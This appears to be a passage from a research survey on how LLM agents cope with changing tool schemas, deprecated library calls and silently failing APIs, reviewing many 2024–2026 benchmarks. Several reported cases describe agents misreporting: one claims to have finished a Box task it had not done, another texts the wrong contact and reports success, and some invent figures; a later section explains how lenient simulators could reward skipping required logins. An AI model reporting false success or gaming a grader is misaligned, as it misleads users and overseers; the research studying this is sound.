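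*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It takes two existing benchmarks and releases their tools in stages, starting with those that the most tasks need, without changing or removing any. On 454 office tasks, GPT-5 passed 26.0 percent when it had only the tools each task required and 30.2 percent when it had the full catalogue. Its token use rose from 27.2 million to 75.8 million. On 63 tasks from a harder benchmark, the pass rate rose from 11.6 to 12.2 percent, which is within the variation between runs, and token use rose from 82.2 million to 100.8 million.

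Ke and colleagues suggest that irrelevant tools help because they give agents more options. For instance, the lists of required tools may leave out tools that are useful for checking or for a different approach.

A higher average can also hide losses. When Ke and colleagues tracked the same tasks across successive stages, agents failed some that they had solved with a smaller catalogue. This loss is 5.3 percent in the paper's summary table but 12.1 percent in its opening figure. Adding tools did some harm by itself, as in MCPEvol-Bench.

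The choice of tasks explains more of the disagreement. ProEvolve's tasks can require the newly added tools, and three of its five models did better after the tools were added. Every task in MCPEvol-Bench was solvable before the new tool existed, so the tool could at most offer a better way to solve it, and could easily distract the agent. MCPEvol-Bench is closer to the situation of a company whose agent repeats the same jobs every day, while ProEvolve is closer to that of a company whose users start asking for new things.

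### Notes and skills from earlier versions

When an API changes, an agent that keeps notes has to unlearn the outdated ones. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers rarely track API versions for the successful calls an agent has stored.

Li and colleagues tested this by giving agents either the full record of their work on earlier versions or a summary of it. Most models made fewer tool calls, but their success stayed the same or fell. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the full record and got worse with the summary, perhaps because the summary overgeneralised about tools that were no longer available. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with either one but made more tool calls.

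Memory looks more useful in EvoHarnessBench, where a method called MemToolAgent raised GPT-5's pass rate on the office tasks from 30.2 to 38.6 percent. Nothing in that benchmark changes or disappears, so notes on what worked at an early stage stay valid. Even with valid notes, however, most of the memory methods did no better on the harder tasks than the agent did without memory.

Qiao and colleagues compared four methods that turn past runs into skills, which are written instructions that an agent can reuse. In the first version of the toolset, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with any of the four methods than without skills. But in the third and fifth versions, it completed fewer tasks with one method, AutoSkill, than without skills.

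The contrast was sharper on tasks whose shortest solution had become longer since the previous version. In the third version, agents using AutoSkill or another method, EvoSkill, scored zero on these tasks on a measure that combines success with efficiency, while agents without skills scored 11 percent. A third method, SkillOpt, had the highest success rate of the four in every version, but it used about 3 million tokens per task to write and revise its skills.

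The team's own system, STEWARD, records which tools each skill depends on and deactivates skills whose tools are no longer available. It completed 39.0 percent of tasks on average, compared with 36.4 percent for SkillOpt. Qiao and colleagues also tested STEWARD without updating its skills after the first version. DeepSeek-V3.2 then completed 33.9 percent of tasks, compared with 36.8 percent with regular updates, and GPT-5.5 completed 39.6 percent, compared with 40.8 percent. Five rounds without updates therefore lowered the completion rate by only one to three percentage points, presumably because the agent was also shown the current tools and could work around an outdated instruction.

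Rebuilding every skill for each version used more tokens than targeted updates and gave worse results with both models. With GPT-5.5, it was also slightly worse than leaving the old skills unchanged. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) examines how to tell which skills need attention. Its benchmark contains 107 pairs from real changes and 174 constructed pairs, along with harmless edits that should not trigger an alarm.

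### Error messages without a changed schema

A benchmark may list "schema drift" as a category without changing any schema. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert nine kinds of failure into existing tests, including timeouts, refused logins and wrong data. They tested seven models on ten groups of tasks, and the failures lowered scores in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

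Little of this drop comes from anything like drift. In the default setting, each call has a 40 percent chance of failing or returning bad data, up to five times per task, but only 3 percent of calls get the schema-drift failure. The small model Qwen3-4B passed about 64 percent of tasks when nothing failed, 53.2 percent with a 5 percent chance of failure, and 21.6 percent in the default setting.

When Bench2Robust simulates schema drift, the agent receives an error such as "Unknown field", but the tool keeps its old schema. The benchmark allows at most two random failures in a row on the same tool, so an agent that keeps repeating the identical call will soon succeed unless the benchmark blocks that tool for the whole task. Bench2Robust therefore rewards repeating the call, but after a real rename that call would never succeed, and the agent should look for the new field name.

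Its recovery results are still relevant to loud changes because they show how poorly a model may react to an error. Qwen3-4B passed 14.9 percent of runs with the schema-drift error. Prompt instructions about when to retry a tool and which alternatives to use raised this to 27.5 percent, and RL on tasks with inserted failures raised it further to 40.0 percent. SFT and RL without these additions barely improved robustness.

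Other benchmarks alter more of the interface. AgentRobustBench, by Zhou and colleagues, also rewrites tool descriptions. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) disturbs different stages of a tool call in 15,456 test cases and reports especially sharp drops in performance when it alters what the tools return. An up-to-date input schema gives the model little protection against altered outputs, since it describes only what to send.

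### Judges and state checks

The same runs can count as an improvement or a decline depending on how they are graded. On the harder tasks in EvoHarnessBench, the full catalogue raised the pass rate from 11.6 to 12.2 percent, but the average score, which includes partial credit, fell from 34.6 to 30.0. The score in MCPEvol-Bench is closer to partial credit, so its one-point declines may correspond to a large fall in completed tasks or to almost none.

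There is some evidence that DeepSeek-Chat, the judge in MCPEvol-Bench, detects real differences. Three human experts ranked each model's runs on the original, middle and late servers, and their rankings agreed fairly well with the judge's (correlations of 0.73 to 0.85). The judge's separate score for planning is harder to interpret, because a user who gets the right train tickets may not care that the agent took a roundabout route. GPT-5.4's planning score fell from 5.71 to 3.87, about twice the fall in its task score.

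Checking the final state avoids such judgments, but the builder has to know what that state should be. This is difficult with live data because the correct list of trains changes every week. *DynamicMCPBench* (Redko, Shumbalov and Kalyuzhnaya, 2026) records a successful run on live MCP servers, extracts the effects that mattered, and checks whether another agent achieves the same effects by whatever steps. It has tested 24 models on 121 servers this way.

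State checks can also be too lenient. Δτ-Bench passes an agent that makes all the required database changes, even if it also makes others.

Drift can also damage the benchmark itself, as it did with ToolBench. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. The audit found that 28 tasks, about a third of the total, needed repair, 43 percent of them because outside software packages, APIs or web pages had changed. If a model's score on such a benchmark falls from one month to the next, the cause may be broken tasks rather than a change in the model.

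### Whether current schemas remove the problem

Schema drift should arguably matter little to agents, because an agent writes each call after reading a schema that the host may have fetched moments earlier. If the provider has updated that schema, the agent has no old code to break.

For announced changes of names and parameters, a current schema seems to prevent most of the invalid calls that strong models would otherwise make. In MCPEvol-Bench, invalid calls did not rise significantly even after five rounds of edits. In Δτ-Bench, outdated skills lowered agents' scores by only a few points when the agents could also see the current tools. The declines in MCPEvol-Bench are weak counterexamples, because they occurred in models that had mostly never used the old version.

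An agent can make a valid call and still get a worse result. In the train-ticket task, the agent read the new description, followed its hint and found fewer trains. Other changes, such as retiring a tool without replacing it, can leave the agent with no good call to make. ProEvolve's deprecations, some of which remove access in this way, lowered every model's success compared with the previous version.

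The argument also depends on the model using what it reads. In the household study, a small model trained on fixed tools sent mostly invalid calls after the tools changed, even though the new schema was in its prompt. The commercial models in these benchmarks do much better, but their makers don't publish which tools they trained on, so it is unclear whether varied training, size or something else explains the difference.

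All the models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026. The newest in MCPEvol-Bench are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest in ProEvolve are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Δτ-Bench has the most recent results, with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In MCPEvol-Bench, newer generations of models improved more reliably in their scores than in the share they lost when the tools changed. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each lost between 13 and 16 percent, but GPT-5.4 still scored 6.24 on the most altered servers, a full point more than GPT-4o scored on the original ones.

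Finally, the argument covers only announced changes. Most of these benchmarks give the model a current description of its tools at the start of every run, but agents on live services do not always get one.

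## Tests of what models remember about old API versions

Many agents work without a list of tools. A coding agent, for example, writes programs that use a software library or call a web API directly. Unless somebody supplies documentation, the agent has to rely on what the model remembers from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and code. Much of that code uses old versions of libraries and APIs.

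### Why the old call can be more probable

PyTorch, a popular library for machine learning, has a function that solves least-squares problems, such as fitting a line to data. Its name has changed twice:

```
torch.gels            deprecated in version 1.2 (August 2019)
torch.lstsq           deprecated in version 1.9 (June 2021)
torch.linalg.lstsq    the replacement
```

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. After `torch.`, it can continue towards either of the last two names. Suppose its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of the old call in a particular piece of code, c:

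P(old | c) / P(new | c) = P(old) / P(new) × P(c | old) / P(c | new)

If the training text contains four old calls for every new one, the first ratio on the right-hand side is 4. If code like the current file's appears ten times as often around new calls as around old ones, the second ratio is 0.1. The odds of the old call are then 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, or a 29 percent chance.

A comment naming the installed version helps only if the model has learned which call belongs to which version. If the model has seen such comments equally often with both calls, the second ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favor of the old call. A model that always picks the most probable option will then write the old call every time, even though it gives the new one a 20 percent chance.

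### Deprecated calls in code completion

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models use deprecated functions when completing code. The researchers collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, including PyTorch. In public code, they found 9,022 functions that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut off each of these functions just before that call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5, write the next line.

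In most cases the models wrote neither the deprecated call nor its replacement. When they did write one of the two, it was the deprecated call 25 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the model. This overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because 32 percent of the prompts came from code that used the deprecated call. The models chose the deprecated call 70 to 90 percent of the time after outdated code and 9 to 18 percent of the time after up-to-date code.

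Wang and colleagues also calculated the probabilities that the six open models gave to each call. The surrounding code strongly influenced these probabilities, making the deprecated call more likely after outdated code and less likely after up-to-date code. An agent working on an old program will therefore tend to continue in the old style, which may be correct if the program still runs on the old version. The study compared names and did not run the code, so some deprecated calls would have worked.

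Replacements outnumbered deprecated calls two to one in the code searched, but the models' training data was probably older and may have contained a larger share of old calls. The balance between old and new calls also varies by function. Rates of deprecated usage were about 50 to 70 percent for PyTorch but around or below 20 percent for NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble when a function moves to another package and people keep using it in similar code, as with `torch.lstsq`.

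The study tested two fixes. ReplaceAPI detects a deprecated call, swaps in the replacement's name and has the model rewrite the rest of the line, including the arguments. It corrected more than 85 percent of the deprecated calls for every open model. InsertPrompt adds an instruction to use the replacement and has the model try again, which worked less reliably. ReplaceAPI needs a list of known replacements and control over how the model generates text, which companies don't usually offer for their commercial models.

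*VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covered far more software, with over 300 Python libraries and 2,000 versions. Models had to fill in missing names in code for a stated version. Their accuracy fell steadily as the code's release year went from 2015 to 2023. This fits the frequency explanation, because people have had longer to write about older releases.

Stating the version number made almost no difference. In tests that ran the completed code, GPT-4o succeeded 71.2 percent of the time with it and 71.0 percent without it. Removing the import statements, which show the libraries in use, lowered its success to 52.8 percent.

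### Writing code for a stated version

A test that matches names can mark a working alternative as an error. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *GitChameleon 2.0* by writing 328 problems with tests that run the model's code on the specified library version. Each problem involves a documented breaking change. One problem is to draw a chart using version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a plotting library. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the old parameter `bw`, but this version requires `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

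Misra and colleagues chose versions from 2014 to 2023 so that most of the models would have seen them in training. The best models still solved only about half of the problems. The table shows the percentage that five of the models solved and the effect of two kinds of help.

| Model | No help | With documentation | After seeing a test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
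| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 61.3 |

The documentation column probably understates what good documentation can do, because the search program that picked three documents for each problem found, on average, only about half of the relevant ones. The error column may overstate how much error messages would help on live services. In the seaborn example, the test's error message names both correct parameters, which is more than many services would provide. The gap between results on the test the model had seen and results on the hidden tests also grew for every model, so some repairs satisfied only the visible test.

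Agents with web search gained more from being able to run their code than from the choice of search engine. Letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DuckDuckGo run its code raised the share of problems it solved from 41.7 percent to 55.3 percent.

A successor, *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), tests newer models on a much larger scale, with about 124,000 items built from 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and the scientific computing library SciPy. It compares stable functions, which stayed the same across all the versions, with evolving ones, which developers added, removed or modified. The models had no tools and, in the main tests, could not reason before answering. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones, while the largest Qwen3.5 model averaged 80.2 and 68.9.

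Some of this gap may reflect rarity rather than confusion between versions, because evolving functions include new ones, which have had less time to appear in training text. But as in VersiCode, stating the version brought no improvement. A model can't work out by reasoning alone that a library's developers renamed a parameter. Extra reasoning raised the scores of the three models that Cipollone and colleagues retested, but the gap still widened towards recent releases.

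Giving models a description of the desired function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues present this as a benefit of documentation, but the description mainly clarifies which function the programmer wants, so the gain doesn't show that documentation corrects a model's outdated knowledge.

In these tests, the models rarely named a function from the wrong version and instead tended to fall back on familiar functions that exist in most versions. Old parameters were a bigger problem. They accounted for roughly 6 to 14 percent of the models' answers when the models had to write out a function's full list of parameters.

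The newest agents do very well on at least one current framework, Nuxt, which is used to build websites. In Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon completed all the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 97 percent. These agents can usually run and correct their code, so the results don't measure how much the models remember.

### When documentation contradicts memory

Supplying current documentation is the obvious remedy, but it works only if the model follows it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, using 270 real changes to Python libraries. All the changes came out after December 2023, by which time the training data of all 11 models had ended. The prompt contained either a short description of the change, such as "function X is deprecated, use Y", or that description plus the function's full documentation. They checked whether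 the model's code used the change at all and, if so, whether the code ran.

With the description alone, 74.6 percent of the programs used the change, and 42.6 percent of those ran. With the documentation, the figures rose to 92.9 and 66.4 percent. Multiplying each pair gives a rough overall success rate of 32 percent without the documentation and 62 percent with it. Modified functions were the hardest. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more strongly with memory than an entirely new function does.

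Their analysis of the failures gives only limited support for this. It covers the most helpful prompt, which also had the models reason first and then check their own work. Of 2,970 programs, 195 ignored the change, and 16.4 percent of those (about 32 programs, or 1 percent of all programs) used only the old function. Another 82 left out what the change required, and some of these may reflect old habits, such as keeping an old parameter. Even if all of them do, the two groups together make up under 4 percent of the programs.

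A further 781 programs used the change but failed to run, most often because of wrong parameters. Some of those parameters may also have been outdated, but many of the failures seem to come from the limited ability of the models tested, which were small and old. The strongest was GPT-4o mini.

A test by Google shows more clearly that documentation can override a model's strong memory. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) gave Gemini models 117 programming requests involving the Gemini API. A program failed if it used one of Google's old client libraries. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed only 6.8 percent of the time from memory. Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 28.2 to 96.6 percent when it could open a short guide to the current library and download the documentation. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved much less.

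Google was testing its own models and software, and the pass rate measures only whether the model chose the right library. Still, the size of the effect suggests that a recent model can set aside a strong preference from pretraining when given clear instructions.

This may not apply to habits that a model learns by practising with fixed tools. Pretraining text contains many versions of a popular library, so a model has usually seen both the old call and its replacement, and the context can influence which one it uses. A frozen tool environment rewards the same form of call in every task, and agents in the household study often kept using that form after the schema changed.

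### Whether the agent looks anything up

Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks something up in the documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and it doesn't recognise an outdated memory as a gap. If a familiar call still runs, no error prompts the agent to search.

In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), agents wrote code without inspecting the library only when the library was well known. They skipped the inspection in 76 percent of trials with pandas, a library for data tables. Agents are therefore least likely to check the libraries they have seen most often, including those whose old versions are common in their training data.

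Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested an agent on features of Next.js 16 that were newer than the model's training data. Next.js is a framework for websites that Vercel develops. Without documentation, the agent passed 53 percent of the tests. It did no better when the documentation was available as an optional skill, which it did not open in 56 percent of cases. An instruction to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79 percent. The agent passed every test when an index of the documentation was in AGENTS.md, a project file that is always in the agent's context. The index also included an instruction to prefer the documentation to the model's training.

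A later comparison, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, covers 12 combinations of agent and model on 21 tasks. With the bundled documentation, the share of tasks solved rose from 71 to 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, from 86 to 95 for GPT-5.4 and from 19 to 52 for Kimi K2.5. The second figure in each pair seems to add newly solved tasks to those the agent had already solved without the documentation, which would hide any task it solved only without it. From version 16.3, Next.js automatically writes a warning into each project's AGENTS.md that its APIs "may all differ from your training data".

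Such files can go out of date too. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update Google's guide by hand, so an old copy could eventually do more harm than good. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examined the effect of an outdated command for running a project's tests. In 64 of 80 runs, the agent used the old command at least once and the software reported success even though no tests had run. Almost all the agents later found a command that worked, and they still fixed the bug in nearly every run, though with extra work.

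### Memory of web services

Most of this evidence concerns installed libraries, which are an easier case than web services. A library stays at one version until somebody upgrades it, and the agent can read its source code and run a trial program without affecting anyone. A web service can change between two calls, its source code is usually private, and a trial call can have real effects, such as paying a refund to a customer.

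Models also recall many web APIs less accurately than they do NumPy. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) tested models on code for real web APIs, and some models' code used invented endpoints in up to 43 percent of tasks. An invented endpoint differs from an outdated one because no earlier version of the service had it.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on working copies of four business services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar. The agents wrote their own code to call the APIs. The grader compared each service's database before and after the task and gave no credit if the agent had changed anything it shouldn't have.

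Without documentation, the agents had only the service's name and address, but they could try calls and read the errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 still completed 76 percent of the 224 tasks, while Llama 4 Scout completed 29 percent. Adding the relevant documentation raised the pass rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. The gain was 14.0 points for Box and 0.5 for Slack, and the Slack gain is within the margin of error. A score that gives partial credit rose by 2.4 points, too little to rule out chance.

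Box's gain is probably larger because in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended, the company added endpoints for Hubs, which are shared collections of files. The table compares the 13 tasks that need these endpoints with the other 35 Box tasks, using the partial-credit score out of 100.

| | Hub tasks | Other Box tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without documentation | 54.1 | 73.1 |
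| Average change with documentation | +19.0 | +3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +31.9 | −1.0 |
| Devstral | +31.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.4 | +7.4 |

The difference remains after accounting for the greater room for improvement on Hub tasks. Documentation recovered about 41 percent of the missing points on Hub tasks (19.0 of 45.9) and 13 percent on the others (3.4 of 26.9). There were only 13 Hub tasks, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain, and Gemini 3 Flash shows the opposite pattern.

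In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to put research files into a new hub in Box. Without documentation, it tried an older feature called Collections, received empty responses, and reported that it had finished. With the documentation, it found the Hub endpoints and completed the task.

Documentation therefore helps most when the model has little or no memory of the endpoint, and it can hurt performance when the model already knows the API. Giving agents the documentation of all four services lowered their average score on Linear by 4.0 points, with drops of 14.9 for GPT-OSS-120B and 13.4 for Kimi K2. With Linear's documentation alone, the average rose by 1.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 11.9 points on Google Calendar even with only the relevant documentation.

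The important case for schema drift lies between these two, where the model remembers an endpoint well but the provider has since changed it. Agent-Diff doesn't test this. The Hub endpoints were additions, so the documentation supplied missing information and didn't have to correct what the model remembered. The copies of the services also stay at one version, so, like StableToolBench, they don't reflect later changes to the real services.

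## Tests in which calls still succeed but their meaning has changed

When an outdated call still succeeds, the agent can learn of the change only from an updated description or the content of a response. If neither shows the change, no training will help. Even an updated description may not be enough. In the map study, the SFT-trained model still made mistakes with the new discounts. Several teams have tested how often agents and developers' checks on them catch such errors when some evidence is available.

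### How often agents notice a wrong value

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use whose simulated services include a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking system. Six models made 1,920 attempts, most of which contained a single faulty tool call. Three kinds of fault returned an error: a timeout, a missing tool, and a parameter name that the service no longer recognised, as happens after a rename. The fourth kind returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one item.

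A separate model then read the tool's result and what the agent wrote next, without being told whether there had been a fault. It judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| A correct result | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A timeout error | 91.6% |
| A missing-tool error | 91.2% |
| An unknown-parameter error | 91.2% |

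Agents raised a problem in 58.8 percent of cases with a wrong value, but they also did so in 26.8 percent of cases where the call had worked. The 58.8 percent therefore overstates how often they detected the wrong value. If they would have raised problems at the 26.8 percent rate regardless, they detected about 44 percent of the wrong values (32.0 of the remaining 73.2 points) and 88 percent of the errors.

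Some of the wrong values, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity, contradicted something the agent already knew. A shop that replies "refund succeeded" after paying 25 cents gives the agent no such sign of an error. The faults also occurred only once, so an agent could get the correct value by repeating the call, whereas after a real change of unit it would get the same response again.

More reasoning did not help the agents notice faults. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before answering with their ordinary counterparts. The share of faults noticed was 9.3 percentage points lower for the reasoning models, though they changed their next action more often. The difference was clearest for Qwen3 and uncertain for DeepSeek, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general. Telling agents to check every result did not help either. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5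 noticed 59.6 percent of the wrong values with that instruction and 60.6 percent without it. All six models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

The wrong values seemed to do little damage to the simulated services. Affected attempts ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model 60.4 percent of the time. Two fault-free runs agreed 63.3 percent of the time, so the difference is within ordinary variation. This is largely due to the test's design, which altered only what the agent read and left the service's data correct. An agent that misreads an account balance misinforms the user without changing the account, whereas a refund in the wrong unit moves the wrong amount of money.

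### Unwanted entries in a successful result

A provider can also add material to its responses without breaking any call. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tests how agents cope with such additions. Its benchmark, WildAGTEval, has 86 simulated functions and 300 conversations. In one condition, functions that look up information return sponsored entries among the real results.

Across ten models, these entries lowered the average share of correct API calls from 59.8 to 47.0 percent. The paper reports this as a 27.3 percent drop, but that is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original, the drop is 21.5 percent. Advisory notices, such as a list of frequently used operations, lowered accuracy only from 75.3 to 73.4 percent.

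In one conversation, a user asked for recipes that take less than 20 minutes. The results labelled some recipes as sponsored, and the agent correctly left these out of the numbered list it presented. When the user asked to see the fifth and seventh, the agent fetched two of the sponsored recipes instead.

The agents had never used the service without advertisements, so the test measures how well they read a cluttered response rather than how well they give up an old assumption. The strongest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4, which is now old.

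An agent can also hide an explicit error from the user. In another conversation, the user wanted to text the last person who had messaged them. The service rejected a request for the whole message history, with an error suggesting that a request for recent messages would work. The agent instead texted the first person in the user's contacts and reported success.

### Checks on repaired programs

Developers can test an agent's work before they use it. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that need repair after the software they run on is upgraded. A model repairs the program, and a release gate runs the repaired version on a few chosen inputs, then releases or blocks it. A false acceptance is a wrong repair that the gate releases.

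One of the changes affects a Python type for named numbers, in which `HIGH` might stand for 3:

```
label = str(ticket.priority)

Python 3.9     "Priority.HIGH"
Python 3.12    "3"
```

The program runs without an error on both versions, but after the upgrade a report that searches for "Priority.HIGH" finds nothing. Suppose a model repairs the program by making it write "Priority.HIGH" for every ticket. A gate that tests only a high-priority ticket lets this repair through, while one that also tests a low-priority ticket blocks it.

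Other changes don't show up with typical inputs. Python 3.12 adds decimal numbers more accurately than 3.9. Both give 6.5 for the sum of 2.5 and 4, but adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 in 3.9 and 1.0 in 3.12. A program that compares its totals with an old ledger will find a mismatch. Someone who has read the release note knows to test a sum like this.

The study has 73 tasks on Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database program SQLite. Sixty-six tasks involve 60 documented changes, and the other seven are unchanged controls. The main experiment limited repairs to a small menu of code fragments, so the team could run every possible repair on the real software, check it against hidden tests and count how many wrong repairs each gate would release. The table gives the results for the 52 affected tasks set aside for testing.

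| Inputs the gate tried | Wrong repairs released | Silent changes only | Changes that raise an error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs | 41.0% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| Typical inputs and one written from the release note | 6.5% | 8.0% | 5.3% |

The extra input did not lead the gate to block more correct repairs. That share stayed at 1.0 percent.

The percentages depend on the menu. With a larger menu, testing on typical inputs alone let through 27.8 percent of wrong repairs, and adding the extra input cut this to 4.5 percent. The team then added 233 fragments chosen because they matched the old program's output on typical inputs. Of the wrong programs built from these fragments, 16.8 percent passed even with the extra input. Most of those were wrong only near a limit or in a part of the changed range that the extra input did not reach.

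These figures cover all possible wrong repairs, including many that a model would rarely choose. When Qwen3-8B picked the repairs from the original menu, the gate released a wrong one in 23.3 percent of attempts with typical inputs and 5.7 percent with the extra input. For GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, the number of wrong repairs released fell from 22 to 7 out of 456 attempts.

The extra input worked less well on whole programs written by GPT-5.6-luna. Among wrong programs that ran without trouble on a typical input, the share released fell only from 71.3 to 48.1 percent, compared with falls from 51.7 to 11.4 percent for gpt-oss-20b and from 65.3 to 11.3 percent for Qwen3.6. The GPT-5.6-luna result comes from only 23 wrong programs across nine documented changes, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Because the model wrote few wrong programs, only 8.2 percent of its attempts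 led to a wrong release with typical inputs, and 5.8 percent with the extra one. A stronger model may make fewer but subtler mistakes, though this sample is too small to tell.

A model can write the extra inputs. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-luna the release note and the requirements but not the program. With up to three of the model's inputs, the gate released 7.0 percent of wrong repairs from the original menu. When the researchers also had the model mark inputs for which the old output was no longer required, so that the gate could ignore them, false acceptances rose to 15.7 percent because the model tended to discard the inputs that exposed the change.

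The method needs a release note, because without one nobody knows which input to add, and a live service may change without publishing one. The gate also needs the correct answers, which the team obtained by running the old program on the old software. A company can keep a copy of Python 3.9, but if a payments provider switches its amounts to cents and shuts down the old version, a customer can compare the new behaviour only with saved responses. Chen and colleagues draw no conclusions about web APIs from their main results.

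### A simulated service that accepted an old login token

They do report a small exploratory finding from simulated web APIs, using tasks from *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the API company Postman. Each task starts with a failed call and a truthful hint. In one, a nightly download fails because its login token, a temporary code that identifies the caller to the service, has expired. The error message includes the address that issues a new one.

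Chen and colleagues sampled six of the public tasks. They counted a run as complete if the main request returned no error and the response contained everything needed to fill in the answer. Three runs met this rule but failed the benchmark's own validator. In all three, the task required a new login, but the run reused the old token and the simulated service accepted it. One of these runs also returned the first record when the task required the second.

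The missing login is probably the reason, but the saved records don't show which of the validator's conditions failed. The three cases show how a run can look complete when a simulated service fails to enforce a rule, but they don't measure how common the problem is.

Suppose a simulated shop used for training accepts expired tokens, its grader checks only the refund, and extra steps reduce reward. RL would then favour skipping the login. A live shop would reject the expired token, so the agent would at least get an error, but it would have had no practice in responding to one.

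A lenient simulator could also defeat an attempt to train agents on changing schemas. Suppose the builder renames `amount` to `refund_amount` in the description, but the simulated endpoint still accepts `amount`. The old call then earns full reward, and the agent has no reason to read the new description. The builder could mistake its high training score for evidence that it handles renamed fields well. Each simulated version therefore has to reject any call that the real version would reject.

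Wan and colleagues built their grader to detect shortcuts. In nearly every task, the simulated service holds a distinctive value that an agent can get only through the correct calls, while an outdated address returns different numbers. The grader checks that the agent has this value and got it from the right response. A reviewer still found six ways to make the grader accept wrong work or reject correct work, and the team fixed them all.

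Some simulated services are deliberately more lenient than the real ones. *CUA-Gym* (2026) offers training environments modelled on real web applications but removes every form of sign-in, so an agent never meets an expired login. Other differences are accidental. *ClawsBench* (2026) compared its simulated services with responses captured from real accounts and found 11 recurring kinds of bug. In some cases, the simulated service returned a fixed value where the real one calculates it, or gave a change to a record the wrong side effects. *MultiVerse* (2026) compared only its Google Calendar service with live accounts. Its services follow the documentation and deliberately leave out changes in how the real services behave, so that scores stay comparable over time.

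### Live services that ignore part of a request

A simulator that follows the documentation can also be stricter than the real service, because documentation seldom mentions what a service ignores. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, tested live commercial APIs for this. One endpoint searches for people by seniority and company size. Its code for vice presidents is `vp`, and it expects a comma in a range of employee numbers. All four of these calls returned a success code:

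| Seniority | Number of employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

The second call looks like a search with no matches. In the third call, the service ignored the range because of the hyphen, so most of the people it returned work at companies of the wrong size. The equal counts in the last two rows show that the range was ignored, and an agent could make the same comparison with one extra call.

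The team altered 219 calls to endpoints from 27 vendors. When the schema stated a rule in a form that software can check, such as a list of allowed values, all 111 bad calls returned an error. When only a sentence in the description stated the rule, 44 of 61 bad calls failed silently. The researchers reached the vendors through Monid, a company where several of them work, which checks requests against the schema before passing them on. An agent that calls a vendor directly may therefore get fewer errors. In 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2 percent of parameters had a rule that software can check.

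Twelve models used endpoints with these silent failures for ordinary tasks. They detected the failure in 12 percent of cases and never repaired it. In 41 percent of cases they told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12 percent they made up a figure. When the schema listed the allowed values, wrong values fell from 88 of 88 calls to 0 of 89.

Li and colleagues did not study changes over time, but an agent with an outdated term would face the same problem. If the vendor had used `vice_president` until last month, an agent that still sent it would now find nobody and get no error.

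### Calls written under one release and executed by another

An agent can read a correct description and write a correct call, and the call can still change meaning before it runs. Kim and Kang show how this can happen with the two GitHub MCP Server releases that differ in their default visibility:

1. The host shows the model the description from version 1.4, in which a new repository is private unless the call asks for a public one.
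2. The model writes a call that gives only the repository's name.
3. While the call waits for a person's approval, the operator goes back to version 1.3.
4. The host sends the approved call unchanged, and version 1.3 makes the repository public.

The model and the person who approved the call both acted correctly. An ordinary MCP call does not indicate which release's description the model read, so the older server cannot detect the mismatch.

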